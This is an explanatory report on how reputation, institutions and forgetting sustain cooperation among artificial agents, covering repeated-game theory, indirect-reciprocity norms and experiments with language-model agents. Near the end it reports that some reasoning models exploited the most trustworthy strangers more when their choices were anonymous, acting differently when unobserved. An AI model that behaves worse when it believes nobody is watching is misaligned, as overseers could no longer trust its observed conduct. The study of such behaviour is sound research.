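# How reputation, institutions and forgetting sustain cooperation among artificial agents

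## Why do self-interested agents need help to cooperate?

An artificial agent here is a program that chooses its own actions when dealing with others, such as a trading bot or a language model that negotiates for a customer. These agents often meet in situations where each can gain by taking advantage of the others, although all of them would do better if none did. Researchers have studied several arrangements that can sustain cooperation in these situations, including reputations, which follow an agent from partner to partner; institutions, which enforce rules; and forgetting, which stops agents from punishing old or mistaken offences for ever.

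Game theorists call this kind of situation a social dilemma. Each player gains by defecting (acting for itself at the others' expense), but all are better off if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, uses the version below, which is called the standard game in the rest of this report. Each cell lists the agent's own payoff and then its partner's.

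| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers would arise if both agents started the round with 1 point and could cooperate by giving up 1 point so that the partner gains 2. If both help, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only one helps, it ends with 0 and its partner with 3. Two delivery-routing agents would be in roughly this position if they could send each other traffic data but doing so took some processing time.

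Suppose the agents play once and never meet again. If the partner cooperates, an agent earns 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns 1 point more whatever the partner does, so it is said to strictly dominate cooperation. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because an agent that has promised to cooperate still earns an extra point by breaking the promise. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models, when told to maximise their own points, also mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas.

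Developers can sometimes make a model more generous by prompting or fine-tuning it. But on the kind of platform that Tewolde considers in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, where agents from different providers buy services from one another and share resources, the operator has little control over what the agents are trying to achieve. The operator can't assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up payoff will last when users keep choosing the agents that earn the most. The operator can, however, change which agents meet, what they know about each other, and what happens after one defects.

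### What repetition can do

The simplest such change is to have the same two agents meet again. Each agent can then treat its partner according to how that partner treated it, which game theorists call direct reciprocity, so it can respond to a defection in the next round. How much this matters depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance after each round that another follows. With δ = 0.8, a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average.

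It matters that the agents don't know which round is the last. If both knew that the game ended at round ten, each would defect in that round, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. Because both would defect in round ten whatever happened before, neither would have a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

With an uncertain end, cooperation can hold. The easiest strategy to analyse is grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever. Suppose both agents follow it, and one of them considers defecting now. Counting each future payoff at the probability that its round takes place, the agent compares two sums:

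- keep cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- defect now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the condition for cooperation into 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round of the betrayal. The denominator is the gap between exploiting a cooperator and living with mutual defection. The result is also easy to see without algebra: defecting wins 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so it fails to pay once the agent expects at least one later round, and δ = 1/2 is where it expects exactly one. At δ = 0.8 the cooperator expects 10 points and the defector 7. At δ = 0.3 the figures are about 2.9 and 3.4, and grim trigger deters nobody. (In games where helping costs c and gives the partner b, the same calculation yields δ ≥ c/b, which is again 1/2 here.)

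The threat also has to be one that an agent would carry out. This one is, because once somebody has defected, each agent expects the other to defect in every remaining round, and the best reply to that is to defect. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if each strategy is a best reply to the others at every point of the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

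Grim trigger is one case of a much more general result, the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the minimum the others could force on it. In the standard game that minimum is 1 point a round, because an agent can always secure at least 1 by defecting. Full cooperation gives both agents more than this, but so do less attractive arrangements. Suppose one agent cooperates every round while its partner cooperates in two rounds out of three and defects in the third. The first agent averages 4/3 points a round and the second 7/3. Both averages are above 1, and at δ = 0.9 neither agent gains by breaking the pattern if the penalty is permanent defection.

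The folk theorem establishes that cooperation is possible, but it does very little to single it out from other equilibria. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a player who cooperates with a partner that will defect whatever happens gets 0 points instead of 1. Tewolde and colleagues make the same caveat about their own theorem, which resembles the folk theorem. They add that even where a cooperative equilibrium exists, a language model may fail to recognise it, choose it or play it correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether models succeed at this.

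### Axelrod's tournaments

The experimental tradition began around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In his first tournament, each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again, in a field that *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts at 63 programs.

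Axelrod's payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which put the grim-trigger threshold at (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), again 1/2. The announced rules of the second tournament gave each match a 0.00346 chance of ending after every move. The continuation probability was therefore about 0.997, well above that threshold, so conditions were about as good for direct reciprocity as they could be. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair.

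Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple and free of envy (not trying to outscore its partner). Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner within a match, but it won overall by establishing long runs of mutual cooperation with many different partners.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the reruns. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, with mechanisms for escaping runs of mutual defection, came first in about 31%, so the original tournament could well have had a different winner by chance. When they added strategies that other researchers had written since, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Which rule wins therefore depends a lot on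 the other strategies in the tournament. The broader finding held up better: successful programs tended to cooperate, to respond to defection and to be willing to forgive.

### Three kinds of artificial agent

Axelrod's entrants were fixed rules. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a strategy as a rule that takes the history of both players' moves and returns a probability of cooperating. It counts about 240 such rules that researchers have collected, including Axelrod's originals. A fixed rule stores only what its author programmed it to store. The Fortran entries received the partner's last move, their own last move, the turn number, both running scores and a random number, and they could keep tallies of their own. One of them, Champion, never reset its counter, so in the reruns by Knight and colleagues a count from one match could carry over into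 the next until they fixed the bug. A fixed rule doesn't want a payoff. The experimenter records the points, and they influence behaviour only if somebody uses them to decide which rules to keep or copy.

Reinforcement learners are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error, so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Here the reward is the game's payoff. Past play affects such an agent through the recent moves its designer lets it observe and through the changes earlier rewards have made to its parameters. In the one-shot game, defecting earns an extra point against any partner, so training rewards defection. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work in which independent learners tend to learn to defect.

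An LLM agent makes its decisions with a large language model. It reads a description of the game in ordinary text, which usually includes a sentence giving its goal. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own total points and, in their main experiments with repeated play, showed it the last three rounds. An agent's history length is the number of past rounds it sees when it decides. The model has no access to earlier rounds unless someone stores them and puts them into the prompt. But it can still draw on its training data, which probably includes a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so the experimenters left out the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels.

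Telling a model to seek points doesn't guarantee that it will do so competently. In some cases, Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, worked out which action was dominant but submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". Results from one kind of agent are therefore hard to apply to another. A tournament of fixed rules tests whether a rule earns well in a particular population. An experiment with learners tests whether reward leads them to such a rule, and one with LLM agents tests whether a model can find it by interpreting the situation.

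### Where repetition falls short

The grim-trigger argument depends on three assumptions: the same two agents keep meeting, punishment happens without outside enforcement, and each agent correctly observes what the other did. All three may fail on a real platform.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when partners change. Suppose N agents pair up at random each round, and each punishes only those who defected against it personally. An agent that defects on one partner gains 1 point now and loses 1 point each time the two meet again. If δ is the probability of another round, the agent expects δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, but on average only one in N − 1 of them will be with the same partner. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ (N − 1)/N, which is 1/2 for two agents, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. In a large open market, the victim will almost never get the chance to retaliate, and the defector's next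 partner won't know about the defection.

Agents also lose points by punishing defectors. Defecting always gains exactly 1 point in the standard game, so a fine of more than 1 point per defection would make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. But if a bystander has to give up a point to punish a stranger, it bears the whole loss, while the benefit goes to everyone who meets the offender later. Each agent would rather leave punishment to others. Doing so while still cooperating is called second-order free-riding, and it recreates the original dilemma, now over whether to punish. Tewolde and colleagues count agents that always cooperate among the second-order free riders, because they never give up points to punish a defector. Even between two agents, a punisher using grim trigger earns a point less in every remaining round than it would by making peace. Both would gain by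 agreeing to start afresh, so the threat deters an agent less if it expects such an agreement.

Mistakes can also end cooperation. In this literature, noise means that an agent defects when it meant to cooperate, or that its cooperation is recorded as a defection. If this happens to 1 in 100 cooperative moves, two grim-trigger agents have about a 98% chance of getting through each round without an error, and the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. By round 50, nearly two in three pairs have stopped cooperating for good, although neither agent meant to defect first. Tit-for-tat is less drastic, but a single error can still set off a long exchange of retaliation.

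### Reputation, institutions and forgetting

Reputation helps agents cooperate when their partners change. An agent's record is the stored information about its past conduct that others can consult, and its reputation is the judgement they form from that record or from what they are told. For example, a buyer who checks a seller's ratings before a first purchase is using the seller's reputation. Reputation makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which agents treat a partner according to how that partner treated others. A defector then faces consequences from agents it has never met, so the odds of meeting the same victim again matter much less.

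An institution is a standing set of rules, with a body or procedure that monitors, judges, sanctions or binds agents. A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent for breaking a rule, such as the fine above. Because the institution imposes it, enforcement no longer depends on a bystander stepping in, though somebody still has to pay for the institution. Some institutions bind agents in advance and need no punishment afterwards. Tewolde gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever fails to clean up must pay for the next cleaning service. The theorem of Tewolde and colleagues covers contracts of this type. It also covers reputation, provided that the records extend to a partner's earlier partners and the game is likely enough to continue. As with repetition, they prove only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, and universal defection remains an equilibrium too.

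Forgetting addresses the errors by making past conduct unavailable to the agent that decides. The agent may see only a short window of history, old entries may lose weight until they vanish, or somebody may delete them. An agent that forgives still remembers the conduct but doesn't act on it, though forgiving and forgetting can look identical from outside. Tit-for-tat, which Axelrod called forgiving, would play the same moves whether it had a complete record and ignored all but the last round or could see only the last round.

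Forgetting and forgiving have different effects when an agent has reason to be selective. If a partner defected once, five rounds ago, and has cooperated since, an agent with a history length of three can't see the defection, and a forgiving agent with the whole record sees it but lets it go. If a partner has instead defected every fifth round for a hundred rounds, the forgiving agent can count twenty defections and change its mind. The agent with the short history sees at most one defection at a time, and in some rounds it sees none.

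## How does a reputation make it pay to help a stranger?

An agent that helps a stranger gives up a point and may never meet that stranger again. The helper can still gain overall if other agents find out and become more willing to help it later. How much the helper gains depends on what those agents observe and how they judge it.

Researchers usually study this in the donation game. In each round, two agents are drawn at random from a large population, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor either cooperates, which means it gives up c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or defects by doing nothing. A round of the standard game amounts to two donations, one in each direction, with b = 2 and c = 1.

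Each agent follows two rules. The action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the recipient's reputation and sometimes the donor's own. The assessment rule determines how observers judge the donor afterwards. Researchers call this pair of rules a social norm. In the simplest models, a reputation is either good or bad, and assessment is public, so all agents share the same judgement of each agent. Only the donor's reputation changes after a round, because the recipient does nothing.

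### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose the action rule is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. An agent that cares only about its own points will follow this rule if helping a good recipient pays and helping a bad one doesn't. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, write the two requirements as follows:

- for a good recipient: [R(G,C) − R(G,D)]Δv > c
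- for a bad recipient: [R(B,C) − R(B,D)]Δv < c

R(G,C) is the probability that observers judge a donor good after it cooperates with a good recipient, and R(G,D) is the probability that they judge it good after it defects on one. The difference between them is how much helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. R(B,C) and R(B,D) are the same probabilities for a bad recipient. Δv, the value of a good reputation, is the number of extra points an agent can expect in later rounds if its reputation is now good rather than bad.

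If observers ignore the donor's own earlier reputation, Δv is b. An agent's reputation then lasts until it next acts as a donor, when observers judge it afresh. Since an agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round it plays, it will be a recipient once, on average, before its next turn as donor. A good agent receives b when it is a recipient, and a bad agent receives nothing.

A good reputation is therefore worth 2 points in the standard game. If observers never make mistakes, R(G,C) = 1 and R(G,D) = 0, so a donor who helps a good recipient gives up 1 point now and gains 2 later. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population. Agents only need to expect many more rounds with somebody, whereas personal retaliation requires many more rounds with the same partner.

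Mistakes reduce the reward for helping. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated by how much. Let m be the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, e the chance that an agent fails to help when it meant to, and d the chance that observers mistake a defection for help. For two well-known norms, simple standing and stern judging (described below), cooperation is stable if

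b/c > 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

If all three error rates are 10%, b/c must exceed about 1.54. At 20%, it must exceed 2.6. The standard game has b/c = 2, so cooperation would survive errors of 10% but not 20%.

Observers may also miss some of what donors do. Kim and Murase found that this doesn't affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see only half of all donations, each donation is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation. But a reputation then lasts twice as long, so it is worth twice as much, and the two effects cancel. What Kim and Murase call reputation fading, where donors can't find out the recipient's reputation when they decide, is much more harmful, because donors can't reward a good reputation they can't see.

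### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a simple assessment rule called image scoring. Each agent has a score that everyone can see. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 when the agent helps and goes down by 1 when it refuses. Each agent also has a fixed threshold k and helps any recipient whose score is at least k. An agent with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone that has helped at least as often as it has refused. The threshold can be low enough that an agent helps everybody or high enough that it helps nobody.

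Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.1. In each generation they drew 125 donor–recipient pairs, so each agent had 2.5 interactions on average, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their points. One run started with a random mixture of thresholds, and by generation 166 every agent had k = 0. Two agents rarely met twice, so direct reciprocity can't explain this result.

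Cooperation was less secure once the simulation allowed occasional mutations. Agents that refused low scorers drove out defectors. With few defectors left, agents that helped everybody did about as well, and their numbers drifted up. Defectors then returned and exploited them, and the cycle started again. Nowak and Sigmund also derived that, for cooperation to last, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score must exceed c/b. This threshold was only 0.1 with the payoffs in their simulation, but it would be 1/2 in the standard game.

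A more basic flaw in image scoring is that observers look only at whether the donor helped, so helping improves the donor's reputation by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad. For a donor to do best by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, that amount times Δv would have to be above c for good recipients and below c for bad ones, which is impossible.

Suppose one of the delivery-routing agents, A, refuses to send traffic data to a known defector, and this lowers A's own score. Agents that look A up later see that it refused somebody, but not that it had a good reason, and some of them refuse to help A. A would have done better to send the data. But if every agent helps defectors to protect its own score, a bad reputation no longer stops a defector from getting help.

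Observers can avoid the contradiction only by making donors exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Glynatsi and colleagues discuss a norm that does this, called generous scoring, in which observers always judge a helper good and sometimes judge a refuser good as well. In the standard game without errors, they would judge a refuser good half the time. Helping then raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1/2, which is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 point, the same as the 1 point the donor gives up by helping. This is a Nash equilibrium because no agent gains by changing its behaviour. However, agents don't lose by changing either, so the population can drift towards agents that help everyone or no one.

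### Standing and the leading eight

The obvious fix is for observers to consider whom the donor refused. This is the idea behind standing, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. An agent loses its good standing by refusing a good recipient, but not by refusing a bad one. The table compares image scoring with two norms that also consider the recipient's reputation. Each cell shows the donor's new reputation, with image scores simplified to good or bad.

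| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Simple standing and stern judging both satisfy the two requirements. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) identified the second as a simple and successful norm. In the standard game, a donor that helps a good recipient gives up 1 point and gains a reputation worth 2. Under simple standing, a donor that helps a bad recipient gives up 1 point and gains nothing, since it would have had a good reputation anyway. Under stern judging, it also loses its good reputation and ends up 3 points worse off. Glynatsi and colleagues show that the two norms tolerate exactly the same error rates. They suggest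 that stern judging does better in evolutionary simulations because a donor that breaks it loses more points.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation, including norms in which observers also consider the donor's own earlier reputation. There are 256 possible assessment rules of this type and 16 action rules, which makes 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the leading eight, sustain almost full cooperation whenever b exceeds c and errors are rare. They have four features in common:

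- Good agents help each other and keep their good reputations by doing so.
- An agent that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good agent can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad agent can become good again by helping a good recipient.

The last of these affects the incentives. Under sixteen other norms, a bad agent becomes good again after its next turn as a donor, even if it refuses to help a good recipient. An agent with a bad reputation then loses b as a recipient but saves c as a donor, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. Cooperation is stable under these norms if b − c > c, or b > 2c. The standard game narrowly fails this condition because b equals 2c.

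Glynatsi and colleagues say that human behaviour largely fits the four features, although the evidence is mixed on whether people accept a justified refusal as justified.

To judge a refusal under these norms, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depended on how the recipient had treated an earlier partner, on that partner's reputation, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, object that many societies probably can't supply this much information.

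### When honest agents disagree

The results on the leading eight also assume that everyone agrees about who is good. In those models, a single observer watches each interaction and tells the rest of the population what happened. If the observer makes a mistake, everybody makes the same mistake, so they still agree.

Suppose instead that each agent keeps its own list of good and bad agents. A and B both follow a leading-eight norm, and each thinks the other is good. A third agent, C, helps somebody, but A mistakes this for a refusal and lists C as bad. The next time C needs help from A, A refuses, as the norm requires. B still thinks C is good, so B sees an unjustified refusal and lists A as bad. Later A needs help from B, and B refuses. A considers itself good, so it lists B as bad. Both have followed the norm throughout, and the only error was A's mistake about C. Under stern judging, A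 and B can turn against each other even sooner, because A will list B as bad as soon as it sees B helping C.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated what happens when such disagreements accumulate. Each agent that wasn't involved in an interaction had a 90% chance of observing it, and each observer had a 5% chance of misreading it. In one set of simulations, a third of the agents followed one of the leading-eight norms, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. After 2 million interactions, followers of stern judging were in effect assigning reputations at random. Followers of a related norm called judging thought everyone was bad, including each other.

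They then let agents imitate more successful ones in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. In each simulation, agents following one of the norms competed against agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected. The leading eight differ only in how observers judge donors that meet bad recipients. The table shows these differences and the share of the time that agents followed each norm. Two of the norms have no common name, so the table uses their usual labels, L4 and L5.

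| Norm | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| Consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| Simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| Staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
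| Judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

Under the four norms with shares below 1%, a bad agent becomes good by refusing another bad agent. Defectors do this every time they meet each other. In the simulations with equal thirds, followers of these four norms considered defectors good 31% to 50% of the time. Judging has a fairly high share in the table, but its followers considered everyone bad and never helped, so they were indistinguishable from defectors.

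Consistent standing did best by a wide margin, but it didn't restore full cooperation. Its followers always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before they do. Even when they observe every interaction, they cooperate less than 70% of the time once the error rate is above 5%. The simulation behind the table also favored cooperation more than the standard game does, because b was five times c rather than twice. Hilbe and colleagues found that defectors can take over from any of these norms if the ratio of b to c is too low.

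Disagreement causes this failure more than error does. Agents that make the same mistake about C will all refuse to help C, and none of them will blame the others for refusing. Hilbe and colleagues therefore suggest that agents could sustain cooperation by discussing what they saw. A public body that settles disagreements might also work. Agents could also replace the labels good and bad with a graded score, as in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. One misread action then moves the score by one step, which may not change how anyone treats the agent.

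### Simple records

In Clark and colleagues' model, an agent's record is a count of its own defections, regardless of whom it defected on or why. Any two agents that read the record see the same number, so they can't disagree about it, provided that the agent it describes can't edit it.

In the model, agents from a very large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each sees only the other's record. A record goes up by 1 whenever the agent defects and, because of noise, sometimes when the agent cooperates. After each round a few agents leave, and newcomers with a record of 0 replace them. All agents use the same tolerance, K. Two agents cooperate if both have records below K, and otherwise both defect.

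The payoffs enter through two numbers. Take the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as one unit. Then g is what an agent gains by defecting on a partner that cooperates, and l is what it loses by cooperating with a partner that defects. In the standard game,

g = (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1 and l = (1 − 0)/(2 − 1) = 1.

Like image scoring, this count ignores context. A defection adds 1 to the record whoever the partner is, so avoiding that mark is worth the same to a given agent with a good partner as with a bad one. But cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by g when the partner cooperates and by l when the partner defects, as a partner with a bad record will. If l is larger than g, avoiding a mark can be worth more than g but less than l. Agents will then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

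How much is avoiding a mark worth? Call the share of agents with records below K x. Suppose that agents live for a long time and noise is rare, and consider an agent with K − 1 marks. It earns 1 unit each time it meets a good partner. When it first meets a bad partner it has to defect, which gives it its last permitted mark, and after that it earns nothing. Its expected earnings before this happens are

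x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x).

If x/(1 − x) were more than l, the agent would rather cooperate with a bad partner than lose its good record. So x must be below l/(1 + l).

Newcomers have the least reason to avoid a mark, because they may leave before they collect K of them. In this model the probability that a newcomer stays long enough to do so is 1 − x. An extra mark therefore costs it (1 − x) × x/(1 − x) = x on average, and it will cooperate with good partners only if x is more than g. Putting the two limits together gives

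g < x < l/(1 + l).

Cooperation is possible only if g is less than l/(1 + l). If it is, Clark and colleagues prove that, with the right K, the share of cooperators (agents with records below K) approaches l/(1 + l) as lifetimes become long and noise becomes rare. In their example with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the limit is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. Both partners need good records before they cooperate, so only about 51% of meetings end in mutual cooperation. In this example, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 2.5, down from 3 in the standard game, and the payoff for being exploited is −1.5, down from 0.

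If K is too low, noise eventually gives almost every long-lived agent a bad record, but if it is too high, newcomers can defect many times before their records count as bad. Clark and colleagues give an example in which agents play for five rounds on average and 2% of cooperative moves are recorded as defections. With K = 1, about 25% of agents have good records in the long run. With K = 2, the figure is about 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, but 65% if everyone starts with a bad one. These figures assume that agents follow the rule, and whether they have an incentive to do so depends on g and l. Letting agents improve their records by cooperating doesn't raise the limit of l/(1 + l).

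The standard game fails the condition, because g is 1 and l/(1 + l) is only 1/2. Changing K doesn't fix this. An agent loses 1 point by helping, whatever its partner does, so for it to help good partners and refuse bad ones, avoiding a mark would have to be worth both more and less than 1 point. Clark and colleagues show that when l is no larger than g, no strategy based on records of this kind can sustain cooperation in a strict equilibrium, meaning one where every agent would do worse by departing from its strategy at any point.

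That leaves several ways to cooperate in the standard game. The result concerns very large populations with noise and a steady supply of newcomers, so it doesn't apply to two agents that keep meeting. It also doesn't apply to norms like simple standing, which use richer records, and it doesn't rule out equilibria that aren't strict, such as generous scoring, though these are fragile for the reasons given above. But it suggests that a bare count of defections is unlikely to work on a platform unless being exploited hurts agents considerably more than exploiting others benefits them.

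### Cooperation without records

In a small enough group, agents can cooperate without any records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) credits this result to the economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994), among others. The mechanism is contagion, in which each agent cooperates until somebody defects on it and then defects on everyone it meets. Its partners do the same, so defection spreads through the group until it comes back to the agent that started it.

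Suppose four agents play the standard game in random pairs, and agent A defects on B, earning 3 points. In the next round, A meets B again with a probability of 1/3, and both defect. Otherwise A and B each meet one of the two agents still cooperating, A earns another 3 points, and everybody defects from the following round on. A's expected total is no higher than the 2/(1 − δ) it would get by always cooperating if 2δ² + 3δ ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 0.69. If each agent punished only those that had defected on it personally, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

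The advantage is greater in larger groups. The number of defecting agents can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to spread to all of a thousand agents. Even with perfect doubling, δ would have to be above 0.92 to deter A, which is still much lower than the 0.999 needed with personal retaliation.

Victims must also be willing to spread the defection by defecting against later partners. A victim could instead keep cooperating, which would slow the spread and leave more partners who still cooperate for it to exploit later. In the standard game with four agents, this never benefits the victim, because cooperating loses a point immediately and gains less than half a point later, but it might in a large group of patient agents.

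Accidental defections are a more serious problem. They spread just as deliberate ones do, and because nobody knows who defected first, the whole group suffers for one agent's act. If 1 in 100 attempts to cooperate became a defection by mistake, a group of a thousand would make about ten such mistakes in the first round, and nearly everyone would soon be defecting.

Clark and colleagues note that contagion can't sustain cooperation when the population is large relative to how long agents expect to keep playing. For groups of intermediate size, theorists have proved results in both directions. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) cites folk theorems for anonymous random matching, which show that cooperation can be sustained, and "anti-folk" theorems, which show that it can't be under other assumptions. For very large communities, *Community Enforcement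 with Endogenous Records* concludes from earlier work that agents need at least some information about their partners' pasts.

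## Do artificial agents act on each other's reputations?

The theory so far assumes that agents treat a partner according to its reputation. Researchers have tested this by giving reputation systems to language models and reinforcement learners, and cooperation usually rises, often by a lot. With language models the rise is hard to interpret, because the reputation system is presented as text in the prompt. A model told to rate its partner's trustworthiness, or told that others will hear about its choice, may cooperate because the prompt resembles a request to behave well. It would then help known defectors as readily as anyone else.

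An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the partner's record. A model that treats good and bad partners alike isn't using the record. The experimenter can also leave all the talk of reputation in the prompt but change the game so that a good reputation no longer brings any benefit. An agent that cooperates to get future help should then stop cooperating.

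### Changing only the partner's record

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, varied the simplest form of record, a single score. They tested five small, freely downloadable models: three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against strangers with public scores from −5 to +5. The prompt also contained a short history that matched the score under image scoring. They told each model in half of the trials that its own choice would go on its public record, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous.

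The reasoning models cooperated with high scorers 53 percentage points more often than with low scorers, and the instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often. Since the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the models must have been responding to the stranger's record. Recording the models' own choices had a smaller effect, raising cooperation by about 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others.

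However, these models weren't simply maximising their points. In the anonymous trials nothing they did could help them later, so defecting would have earned them more against a stranger with any score. They had probably learned from human writing that people who help others deserve help. The reasoning models did show one hint of calculation when their choice was anonymous, sometimes defecting more against strangers with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out.

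Outside the laboratory, an agent may know a partner's group, how that group usually behaves, and what the partner itself has done. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated these three kinds of information. Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made a series of one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen ran the experiment on 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

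When agents knew only the group names and had no history, they typically gave about 2 points more to the member of their own group. Seeing ten rounds of play added another 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. Favouritism fell to about zero when the groups in the script treated each other equally, and it reversed when the agent's own group favoured the other side. This happened on all 15 models, so the agents were mostly copying what they had seen their group do.

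An individual's record could override this. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider had been generous, eleven models sided with the outsider, but the four smallest sided with their own group. On a platform where agents carry their provider's name, a small model might therefore prefer an unreliable agent from its own provider to a reliable one from elsewhere.

The study also shows that a prompt can easily produce an effect that looks social. In earlier experiments on group favouritism, agents divided points that they couldn't keep. When Chen used that version, group names alone produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism on the models that showed the effect, three times as much as when giving required a sacrifice. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the 3.8-point effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models kept a sizeable effect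 under all four wordings that Chen tried.

But stronger models don't always discriminate more. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study, split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds of play, though it did respond to scripted histories in which the groups were sharply divided.

### Removing the reason to cooperate

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the incentives instead. Nine agents, all running on the same model, played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. Each game lasted 36 rounds, so every pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. Because no pair met again, only third parties could reward a donor for helping. The prompt described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

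Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In the version with gossip, the recipient then chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a message for a public log. Donors could read the whole log before deciding, and the prompt included a warning that the recipient would write about their choice.

If the game has no known end, gossip can make cooperation an equilibrium. The condition is δ ≥ c/b. This threshold is 0.2 with these payoffs (it would be 1/2 in the standard game), and the researchers set δ to 0.99. Without gossip, nobody else learns what a donor did, so a self-interested agent should defect. It should also defect if everyone knows which round is the last, even with gossip, because cooperation still unravels backwards from that round. An agent that cooperates only because it has read about gossip would cooperate in both gossip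 versions, whether or not the last round is known. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
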